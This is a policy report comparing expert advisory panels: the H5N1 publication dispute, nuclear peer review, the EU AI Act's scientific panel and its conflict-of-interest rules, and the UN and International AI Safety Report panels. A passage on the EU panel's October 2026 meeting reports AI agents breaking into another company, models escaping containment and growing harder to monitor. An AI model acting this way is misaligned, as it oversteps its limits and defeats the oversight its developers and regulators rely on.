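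The group's report came out twenty months after the group was announced. Nine months after the announcement, Iljazi told the members that meaningful improvements in AI models were now arriving within weeks. A temporary working group on this timetable can help an organisation set policy or write a testing standard, but it can't review a model before release.

Choosing specialists for the topic clearly mattered most of the three features of membership, because three board members couldn't have covered all four subjects. Regional spread had the effects described above. Rotation couldn't matter because the group existed for one year.

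### The US biosecurity board and the H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. NIH had helped fund the research. The US government asked its biosecurity board, whose members were mostly scientists and public health experts, whether the journals should publish the details.

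In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and data that would let others repeat the work. In February 2012 WHO brought 22 people together in Geneva to discuss the same papers. That group, which included the two lead researchers and many influenza specialists, favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

The US board met again at the end of March. It read revised versions of the papers, heard from Fouchier and Kawaoka, and received a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

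Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper. In April he complained in a letter to NIH that officials had picked an agenda and speakers that were bound to produce the result. He argued that the board had heard at length from researchers with a stake in publication and too little from disinterested experts who could test their claims. NIH rejected the charge. The board said it changed its mind because the revised papers and the new information had altered its view of the risks and benefits.

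Both accounts could be partly true. The board's membership was much the same in December and March, so rotation can't explain the reversal. But the papers, the briefings and the speakers all changed together, and the votes aren't enough to separate their effects. The split on Fouchier's paper shows that members with the same information still disagreed about what it meant.

Of these cases, the Geneva meeting comes closest to a second panel on the same question. An international group dominated by influenza specialists preferred full publication two months after an American board with a wider mix of fields had unanimously opposed it. The Geneva group also included the papers' lead authors and had information that the board lacked in December, so regional balance or specialist knowledge may not explain the difference. At most, the case is evidence that a panel shouldn't include the people whose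 work it reviews.

An AI panel will face Osterholm's problem whenever it reviews a company's own safety evaluation, because the people who ran the tests know the most about them and the panel has to hear from them. The panel could reduce the problem by letting its members choose some of the speakers and by inviting an independent specialist to respond to each company presentation. It could also publish the agenda and the reasons for each invitation, so that outvoted members can argue from evidence rather than suspicion.

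Membership of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity remained unstable. In July 2014 NIH ended the service of 11 members at once, many of whom had served since the early years, and the board lost much of its first-hand knowledge of the H5N1 dispute. In September 2026 it had five voting members left, fewer than the number who had voted against Fouchier's paper.

### Peer review of nuclear power plants

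American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Both organizations borrow reviewers from other operators, much as an AI review body might borrow a safety researcher from one company to examine another's work. Neither is an advisory panel to a regulator.

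An INPO review team has about 20 people. Some are permanent INPO staff, and others are on loan from other plants for that review. A maintenance manager looks at maintenance and a reactor operator watches the control room. The team spends around two weeks on site, interviews staff, watches them work and compares what it sees with INPO's written standards. INPO returns to each American plant about every two years. WANO runs similar reviews with international teams, and since the Fukushima accident in 2011 it has aimed to visit each plant about every four years instead of every six.

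This arrangement lets reviewers rotate without losing continuity. The visiting peers change every time and bring recent experience, while the permanent staff remember the last review and keep the standards consistent. The peers also take ideas back to their own plants, which gives their employers a reason to lend good people. An AI review body could copy this structure with a small permanent staff and specialists borrowed for short periods.

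INPO sends its reports to the plant and its senior managers but doesn't publish them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can read them but doesn't make them public. INPO also gives each plant an overall grade, which it shares with chief executives across the industry, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The argument for secrecy is that staff will admit more to a fellow operator if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a court case. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviewers were too lenient with a colleague.

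The best-known study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is broadly favourable. Rees found that executives hated to look bad in front of their peers, and that they policed each other because an accident at any plant would threaten all of them. But he also found that INPO relied on the regulator's backing. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator found operators asleep on duty and ordered the plant to shut. INPO's president wrote to the company's board about its management only after the shutdown order, and the company's top executives then left.

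Peer reviewers have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the regulator's inspectors had caught it. The Fukushima accident exposed a gap in WANO's reviews, which had concentrated on daily operation and paid much less attention to severe accidents and emergency plans. WANO later widened its reviews to cover them. Reviewers from the same profession can miss the same problems, so a team of only AI company engineers would need outsiders such as virologists or security specialists.

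Almost nobody outside the industry can compare the reports of different WANO teams, so it is hard to say how much regional mixing improves their advice. There is better evidence on whether this approach would transfer to a more competitive industry. In 2011, the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that offshore oil companies create a safety body like INPO. It also warned that oil companies compete and guard their technology far more than American nuclear operators do. AI companies look more like the oil companies in this respect. An engineer on loan from a rival might learn how a new model was trained, so a company might prefer a weaker reviewer to one who could use that knowledge at a competitor.

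### The Trieste simulation and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has no scientific advisory board like the OPCW's. Its member countries have been considering a "hybrid" design, in which experts from every member country would first discuss a topic and a smaller group would then study it. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 national and regional academies, tested this design in Trieste, Italy, with AI as the topic and with help from the US National Academies. The partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* gives the full account.

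The organisers had held an online meeting in November 2023 to stand in for the large open body and narrow the questions. In Trieste they gathered 38 participants from 32 countries, covering all five UN regional groups, and invited another 20 people to observe online. The vice-chairs came from institutions in Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Switzerland and the United States, and the rapporteurs from institutions in Iran and Argentina. Over two days the participants heard three briefings, split into two groups to discuss how AI could help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and security, and then went through a draft report together.

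The participants agreed that AI tools for designing proteins were immediately relevant to the treaty, because someone could use them to design toxins. They also agreed that turning an AI's digital design into a weapon still took a laboratory and skilled people, and they knew of no reported attempt to make a biological weapon with AI. Some of these points are now out of date, because AI models have improved a great deal since early 2024. The group expected this and wanted AI to be a standing item on the agenda of any future advisory body.

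The organisers concluded that the two meetings had succeeded as a test of the idea, but they were judging their own event. The test was also an easy one, because the participants did not try to write recommendations and so never had to settle a disagreement that a government might care about. According to the report, the small groups in Trieste raised many of the same issues as the November meeting, so if the open stage was meant to narrow the topic for the specialists, it didn't narrow it much.

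The participants agreed that they needed other experts. They suggested a temporary working group with people from virology, microbiology, biochemistry and AI, and the OPCW set up a similar group for chemistry ten months later. This was a reasonable conclusion for a diverse panel with two days and a very broad question. It also suggests that a regionally balanced group is better at deciding which questions deserve attention than at answering the technical ones.

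Regional balance may have shaped the discussion of how AI could affect the gap between rich and poor countries. Participants thought that AI could narrow the gap by making information easier to share, but also that it could widen the gap, since poorer countries may lack the money and skills to use it. The report notes that these claims appear to conflict and explains that the hopeful one ignored the cost of running the tools. Someone who has run a laboratory on a small budget would be likely to notice that omission. But the meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which bars people from revealing who said what, so readers cannot check whether a member from a poorer country raised the point. An AI panel could protect its members in the same way and still publish a count of how many supported each view.

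The simulation also left out the need for governments to agree, which has caused the most trouble since. The organisers could invite anyone they chose. For a real body, the treaty's members must decide by consensus who may join, who pays and which topics it may study. At their 2022 review conference, the members set up a working group to negotiate these terms and other measures to strengthen the treaty. In December 2024 the group failed to agree on a package that would have created the advisory body. Talks continued in 2025, and the next review conference is due by 2027.

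## The European Union's scientific panel on AI

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law regulating AI, requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set up a scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, and can also help national authorities. Its advice covers how to evaluate models and which ones carry systemic risk, meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

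The European Commission adopted the panel's rules in March 2025 and invited applications that June, according to its *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). It appointed the members on 1 June 2026, almost 15 months after adopting the rules, even though it had no treaty conference to slow it down.

### Sixty seats and two-year terms

The panel may have up to 60 members, who serve as individuals for two years. The Commission can renew their terms without limit. At least four-fifths must be citizens of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), which are the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of these countries gets one to three seats, provided that somebody suitable applies and the panel can still cover the fields it needs. These rules put expertise ahead of regional balance, unlike the OPCW's.

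Qualified applicants who are not appointed go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members who leave early. The list expires with the panel's term. The rules do not stagger members' terms, so all 60 will end together in mid-2028, and continuity will depend on how many members the Commission reappoints.

Very small groups do most of the panel's work. For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors after consulting the panel's chair and considering the members' expertise, availability and conflicts of interest. The panel is therefore partly a standing board and partly a roster of experts for individual tasks.

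The AI Office has a lot of control over the panel that is supposed to warn it. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members can start work on their own initiative, but they do it unpaid, so the AI Office's questions will probably get more of their time. The AI Office and the Commission's in-house research service jointly provide the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure.

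### How the panel issues a qualified alert

The panel's strongest power is issuing qualified alerts. Under the AI Act, it can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk.

Suppose four members suspect a newly released model can break into company networks without human help. They can start preparing an alert without permission. If they want more evidence, any three members can ask the chair for a hearing with outside experts or companies, and the chair can ask the secretariat to organise it. The four then write down the facts and their reasons, and the whole panel votes.

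The alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 out of 60. This appears to count everyone on the panel, so not replying to the email has the same effect as voting no. The panel can reduce this effect by adopting a "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do. It can ask for more information first, in which case the two weeks don't start until it has a complete alert. It may demand documents from the company, evaluate the model, or require the company to reduce the risk, and in the most serious cases the Commission can restrict the model or take it off the market. The AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member countries, before any of these steps. If the Office decides to act, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise on the measures. Otherwise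 it closes the alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to give the panel or the public a reason.

The panel can therefore make the AI Office promptly examine a risk but can't make it act. That is still more power than the OPCW's board or the US biosecurity board has.

### How the panel gets information from a company

The panel can't demand documents from a company itself, so it has to go through the AI Office.

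The request must come from a member whom the Commission or the secretariat has appointed as rapporteur for a task, and at least a third of the members (20 out of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must take account of trade secrets. It must explain any refusal to the panel. If it agrees, it can prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the company.

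Before seeing the company's answer, the rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and explain how the group will keep it secure. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a leak. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the material, and only for a limited time.

These rules create two problems for alerts. First, the four members in the example began on their own initiative, so none of them is necessarily a rapporteur, and they may be unable to request company documents until the Commission appoints one. Second, if an alert relies on company documents, up to 57 members will have to vote on evidence they can't read. They will depend heavily on the three who can read it, so those three members' conflicts of interest matter more than anyone else's.

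The timetable also rules out most pre-release reviews. The AI Office's two weeks alone could use up all the notice that outside evaluators often get, and the company would then need time to answer. The panel is therefore better suited to models already on the market.

### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The Commission published a draft in autumn 2024 and asked for comments. *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the final version differed significantly on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency.

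The clearest change is to the vote needed to send an alert, which went from a qualified majority in the draft to only a simple majority in the final rules. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had asked for this change in *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024). It argued that there was little reason to make alerts so hard to send, because an alert doesn't automatically lead to any action. Others may have asked for the same change, so this doesn't prove that the institute persuaded the Commission.

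Its other requests had mixed results:

| What the institute asked for | What the final rules contain |
|---|---|
| A new call for applications whenever a dismissed member needs replacing, because a reserve list goes out of date | The reserve list first, and a new call "where necessary" |
| A detailed list of technical skills that the panel must have | A general requirement for up-to-date scientific, technical or sociotechnical expertise |
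| A duty to consult civil society, academia and industry on opinions and alerts | Optional hearings |
| Publication of declarations of interests within two weeks | Publication "without undue delay" |
| Publication of alerts, without naming the model or company | No duty to publish alerts |
| Publication of who serves as rapporteur and contributor | No duty to publish this |
| A public summary of the AI Office's decision on each alert | No duty to publish this |

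The arrangements in the last three rows will make it hard for outsiders to judge the panel. There are good reasons to keep some alerts secret, such as those describing a weakness that attackers could use. But removing identifying details, as the institute proposed, would have dealt with part of that problem, and a summary of the AI Office's decision could be published months later.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) was more worried about who would sit on the panel. Its September 2024 letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, warned that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academic research to influence regulators indirectly. ICCL thought this would make it impossible for the Commission to manage conflicts of interest within the panel. It also predicted that companies would successfully challenge the panel's work in court if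 members weren't impartial. ICCL was more positive after reading the draft. Its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) praised the Commission for making the absence of conflicts a selection criterion, but suggested three improvements.

### Who the members are

The European Commission's list of members has 60 names, so the panel is full. Forty-seven members are nationals of EU countries, two are from Iceland and Norway, and 11 are from outside the EEA. The four-fifths rule allows 12 from outside, one more than the Commission appointed. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have two members each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each. Every EU country has at least one member, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have the maximum of three. Liechtenstein has none, which the rules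 allow if nobody suitable applied.

Nationality is a poor guide to where members work, as the OPCW's working group on AI also showed. The employers in this table come from announcements by the University of Cambridge, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) and CAIS (2026), the Center for AI Safety, and from an Italian news report, Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*:

| Member | Nationality | Employer |
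|---|---|---|
| Walter Quattrociocchi | Italian | Sapienza University of Rome |
| Alessandro Abate | Italian | University of Oxford |
| Lorenzo Pacchiardi | Italian | University of Cambridge |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (chair) | Irish | University of Cambridge |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Spanish | University of Cambridge |
| Mantas Mazeika | Lithuanian | Center for AI Safety, United States |
| Sahar Abdelnabi | Egyptian | ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Germany |
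| Maksym Andriushchenko | Ukrainian | ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Germany |

Only one of the three Italians works in Italy. Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko work in Germany but hold two of the 12 places for people from elsewhere, while Mazeika works for an American organisation and counts as a European. A rule based on workplace would probably have led to a panel with fewer people from the British and American institutes where much AI safety research takes place.

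The three Cambridge members all belong to one research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Two other panel members, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, used to work there. Five people linked to one centre is a lot for a panel drawn from 37 countries, although this may be due more to how few places study these questions than to favouritism. The Commission should still avoid choosing all three people for a task from the same circle, because colleagues are less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

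According to the Commission, most members are academics, and the rest work in bodies linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. The Commission lists their expertise as including capability evaluation, cyber offence, companies' own cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power. The panel also includes legal scholars (such as Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard), an economist (Jakub Growiec) and a former member of Iceland's parliament (Halldóra Mogensen). These members would be more useful on what the Act requires, or on how AI affects society, than on whether a laboratory trial was large enough.

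The panel's non-EEA places seem to have gone largely to specialists who are hard to find. The two members best known for their work on biological risks, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, are Australian and Canadian. Miles Brundage, an American, and Jacob Hilton, who is British, both used to work at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, is Canadian. A stricter nationality rule would have excluded people the panel might have struggled to replace.

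### Whether the independence rule covers an employer's contracts

During their term, members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule has no cooling-off period, so someone could join the panel days after leaving an AI company. Former employees such as Brundage, Hilton and Karl Tuyls, who worked at Google DeepMind, can tell the panel how AI companies work from the inside, but former employees may also hold shares in their old company. The rule doesn't cover shares, which members have to declare but don't have to sell.

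Marius Hobbhahn's case is harder because it is unclear whether the rule covers a contract held by a panel member's organisation rather than by the member personally. Hobbhahn, a German member of the panel, is the chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies before release. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Foresight Institute's profile page *Marius Hobbhahn*.

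Read literally, the ban doesn't exclude Hobbhahn, because it applies to "the expert" and doesn't mention the expert's employer. The next paragraph tells members to declare the relevant interests of close family, which suggests that the ban's narrower wording was deliberate. The Commission also appointed Hobbhahn although his job is well known, so it probably reads the ban narrowly.

A reasonable argument on the other side is that the same sentence starts by requiring members to be independent from any provider, so a court could treat the ban on jobs and contracts as the minimum that independence requires. The argument is stronger for Hobbhahn than it would be for a junior researcher at a contractor, because he co-founded and runs the company, and its success depends partly on AI companies continuing to work with it.

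Read literally, the rule could be a problem for Hobbhahn because of Apollo's own software. Apollo sells Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write code. The AI Act's definition of a provider, which SpringLex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* prints with the rule, covers anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name, not only makers of large models. If Watcher itself uses AI and Apollo sells it in the EU, Apollo may be a provider and Hobbhahn may be an employee of one.

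Such a strict reading would also disqualify many professors, because a university that offers its students an AI tutor under its own name could count as a provider. The phrase about ties that "could affect" independence probably prevents this. It also means that members aren't excluded just for paying for ChatGPT, which involves a contract with OpenAI. But if the test is whether a tie could affect a member's judgement, an employer's large contract seems more concerning than many personal ones.

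The most sensible interpretation is that an employer's contract doesn't disqualify a member, but the member must declare it and the Commission must manage any conflict it creates. In its call for applications, the European Commission (2025) told candidates to declare any interest that people could reasonably see as compromising their independence. Apollo's work for AI companies clearly meets that test, as would any stake Hobbhahn has in Apollo. Article 68 of the Act also makes the AI Office responsible for managing conflicts (ai-act-law.eu).

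The Commission publishes the members' declarations and biographies, so outsiders can check for shares, past jobs and clients. The declarations don't show how the Commission handled the ties that members disclosed. The Commission's announcements about the panel don't mention a recusal by Hobbhahn or explain how the rule applies to him.

The Commission can avoid appointing him as rapporteur on a model that Apollo has tested. Votes are more difficult because the regulation doesn't specify whether a member with a conflict may vote on an alert, and leaves such details to the rules of procedure. If an alert needs 31 votes from the full panel, recusal has the same effect as voting no. If ten members withdrew because of ties to the company, the alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes. It would then be harder to issue an alert about a company with ties to many members than about one with none.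 The panel could fix this by leaving recused members out of the total, as the US biosecurity board does when it counts a quorum.

Excluding Hobbhahn altogether would be a waste, because few people know as much about testing models before release. It would be better to make him a non-voting specialist whenever Apollo has tested the model in question. But Apollo's tests appear in the model reports for several of OpenAI's and Anthropic's main releases, so he might lack a vote in many of the cases where his knowledge is most useful. His ties could also cause the opposite problem, since OpenAI could object to an alert that a contractor of Anthropic had helped to write.

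The independence rule doesn't address ties to the Commission, which raise a separate question. In August, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that Abate had become Lead Scientific Adviser, a post in the AI Office. He was still on the panel's list in November. If he holds both positions, he is advising the AI Office as a member of its staff while sitting on a panel meant to advise it independently.

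The Commission also buys expertise from outside organisations. The Irish Times (2026) reported that METR, an evaluation nonprofit, and EquiStamp, a company that stress-tests AI, have Commission contracts to build tools for judging the risks of powerful models, and that Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, has one for work on loss of control. Hjalmar Wijk, a Swedish member of the panel, led METR's 2024 study comparing AI agents with human researchers. Members whose employers work for the Commission may hesitate to tell the AI Office that its methods are poor.

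### The Advisory Forum

People who work for AI companies can advise through a separate body, the Advisory Forum, which covers the AI Act as a whole and which the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel. The forum has 174 members, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). They come from industry, including small firms and startups, as well as from universities and civil society. EU agencies and standards bodies have a permanent role, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

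The forum is open about whom its members represent. In November it elected two co-chairs, one for its commercial members and one for the rest, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The first is an executive at Starkdata, a Portuguese data company, and the second works for a digital rights organisation. The US biodefense board also has industry seats, but the EU has put its industry members in a separate body from the scientists who can issue alerts.

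That separation protects the panel from the most obvious conflicts, but it leaves the panel with little of the companies' knowledge. The forum discussed AI companions and AI agents at its November meeting, and it also covers technical standards. It is also a poor place to examine one company's test results in detail, because it has 174 members with many different interests. To find out how companies test their models, the panel will have to rely on former employees, outside evaluators such as Hobbhahn, hearings and requests for information.

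### What the panel has done so far

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss of control, in which AI systems act outside the limits their developers set. It also discussed whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Loss of control was no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

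After the meeting, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The Commission describes these as the AI Office's own requests, so the panel doesn't seem to have used its power to initiate a request if 20 members support it.

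This is the best public evidence that the panel has influenced anything, and it isn't strong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, and monitoring had been on the agenda on 9 October. But anyone following the news would have asked most of these questions, and the Commission hasn't said which ones came from the panel.

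The membership list doesn't help settle this, because it shows that the panel includes experts on loss of control but not whether they wrote the questions, or whether the AI Office would have left anything out without them. Since the Commission doesn't have to publish rapporteurs' names, outsiders may not be able to tell which of the 60 members do most of the work.

On 23 November, almost six months into its two-year term, the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and invited members to suggest topics for future work. Members then discussed the scope of their first projects in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

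The Commission had announced no opinion or qualified alert from the panel by 25 November. The panel had probably issued no opinions, because the Commission has to publish them unless they contain trade secrets or other sensitive material. It is much less clear whether the panel had issued any alerts, because the Commission has no duty to publish them. The AI Office was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, so an alert about the same incidents might have added little.

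In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and a group of researchers asked EU leaders to follow the AI Office's questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies say about their own tests. If the Commission starts evaluating models, it can appoint panel members as evaluators. The regulation requires the Commission to take a member off a panel task if working as an evaluator could affect their impartiality on it.

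## International AI panels and regional representation

The EU's scientific panel draws mainly on Europeans, but the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI recruit AI experts from most of the world. The UN panel published its first report in July 2026.

Both bodies review existing research on AI and tell governments what it shows. Neither checks a company's tests of a particular model. Their records are useful for learning how to fill seats from many countries and who then controls the text, but they can't show whether such a panel would notice a badly designed laboratory trial.

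### The International AI Safety Report

According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes the procedures for the first edition. The chair appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on the report's scope and wording. The advisory panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If members disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, and if they can't find one, the chair decides. Members who still object can put their view in a footnote or an appendix.

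More than 30 nominees can therefore comment on the text, and none can block it. But a great deal depends on one person's judgement, although the footnotes would at least let readers see a serious dispute.

Governments choose their own nominees, and many choose officials. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 lists 28 national nominees, about half of whom worked for ministries or other state bodies. Two were company executives, including the chief technology officer of Sony. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department, but the United States is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition. Officials can warn the chair which findings their governments will dispute. According to the notice, they are also expected to promote the report at home. But few of them would be well placed to judge whether a trial had enough participants.

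The writers come from a much narrower range of regions than the panel. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers besides the chair, almost all at European or North American institutions. One exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Beijing-based Concordia AI. Most of the regional diversity is therefore among the people who comment on drafts.

Companies also comment on the draft, and the 2026 edition names 18 industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They read the same consolidated draft as the advisory panel, the senior advisers and about 30 civil society organisations, one of which, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's software industry. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". OpenAI, for example, can point out an error about its models but can't insist on a correction. Readers can see from the list of reviewers which companies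 commented, but not what changes they asked for.

The procedures on the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report* (2024) address conflicts of interest only through a principle that reports should be transparent about contributors' interests. They don't cover recusal, cooling-off periods or who should examine disclosed interests. The page records one update since publication, to the list of members.

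The 2026 edition lists contributors' employers, so a reader can see that one writer, Charlotte Stix, works for the testing company Apollo Research. An employer's name doesn't show whether a writer holds shares or receives grants. A light disclosure rule is defensible for a long survey of published research, because each of the 33 writers has limited influence and outsiders can check the sources, but it would be much too weak for three people reading one company's confidential test results.

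### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly established the UN's panel through a resolution it adopted by consensus in August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The recommended list must balance regions and genders, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees can't join. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

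More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Philippine outlet Inquirer reported that the UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General's final list had 19 women and 21 men. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes the post as unpaid. This favours people whose employers will give them the time.

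The members have 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Fifteen come from the UN regional group that covers western Europe, North America and Australia, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from eastern Europe. This is a wider spread than on any other AI panel described so far. The nationality limit, like those at the OPCW and in the EU, doesn't account for where people work. The separate limit on affiliation partly makes up for this, because it stops one university or company from filling several seats with people of different nationalities.

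On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly approved the appointments to the artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Such appointments usually pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member countries did not vote.

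The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The objection about authority is weak, since the panel can't regulate anything or even recommend policies. The complaint about selection is stronger. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but those don't show why it chose these 40 people out of about 2,600.

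Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the nominee helped manage a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine couldn't oppose one of them separately. The resolution requires experts to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and throughout their term, but it doesn't say who examines the disclosures or when a member must withdraw.

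It also doesn't specify how the panel should settle disagreements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member countries that sets such rules. At the February vote, Britain urged the new members to agree on their own procedures and publish them.

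| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes members | 29 countries and three international organisations, one each | The Secretary-General, after an open call |
| Who appoints them | Whoever nominates them | General Assembly |
| Term | Not fixed; membership reviewed after each AI summit | Three years, all ending on 11 February 2029 |
| Balance | One nominee per participating country | Regional and gender balance; at most two members per nationality or affiliation |
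| Who settles disagreements | The chair, with dissent in footnotes or an appendix | Founding resolution doesn't say |
| Role of companies | 18 comment on the draft | People from the private sector can be members |
| Conflict rule | Transparency about contributors' interests | Disclosure at nomination and during the term |

An earlier proposal, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), would have kept companies further from the panel by limiting its main committee to experts with no current ties to industry or government. Companies would have given their views through a separate council, and each working group of 15 to 20 people could have included up to three experts with industry ties. This would have given the panel access to company knowledge while making clear who supplied it. The proposal would also have let a council of 40 countries rewrite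 the report by a two-thirds vote, a provision the panel is better off without.

### Criticism of the UN panel's first report

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026 and finished its report in about three months, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that it represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that nobody is expected to endorse every point.

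Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected to the report in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a week after the co-chairs presented it. They argued that the panel's job is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and that 40 experts from different fields and regions must have disagreed about something. Readers can't see what the disputes were or how the panel resolved them.

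This seems mostly right, but the report does describe conflicting evidence. It cites an American study that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI, alongside Danish data showing almost no effect. It also has a section on questions that research can't yet answer. But it doesn't describe any disagreement among members about how to interpret the same evidence, so a government couldn't learn from it whether African and American members disagreed about how urgent the risks of frontier models were.

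Tucker and colleagues also pointed out that the panel criticises companies for designing the tests of their own models, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. For the report's main figures on capabilities, "organisations close to them" is the more accurate description. Scores on three hard benchmarks come from Scale AI and Epoch AI, and the estimate of how fast AI agents are improving comes from METR, which relies on AI companies for early access to models. The panel could hardly have ignored this evidence, because few others measure these things, but it could have said how much each source depends on developers and whether that changed its confidence.

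The UN panel also draws some of its evidence from the *International AI Safety Report*, which it cites repeatedly. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the report's panel in July 2025, is a member of the UN panel, as are two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the report's panel, now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. These people are well qualified, but because of this overlap, agreement between the two panels' reports does not amount to two independent findings.

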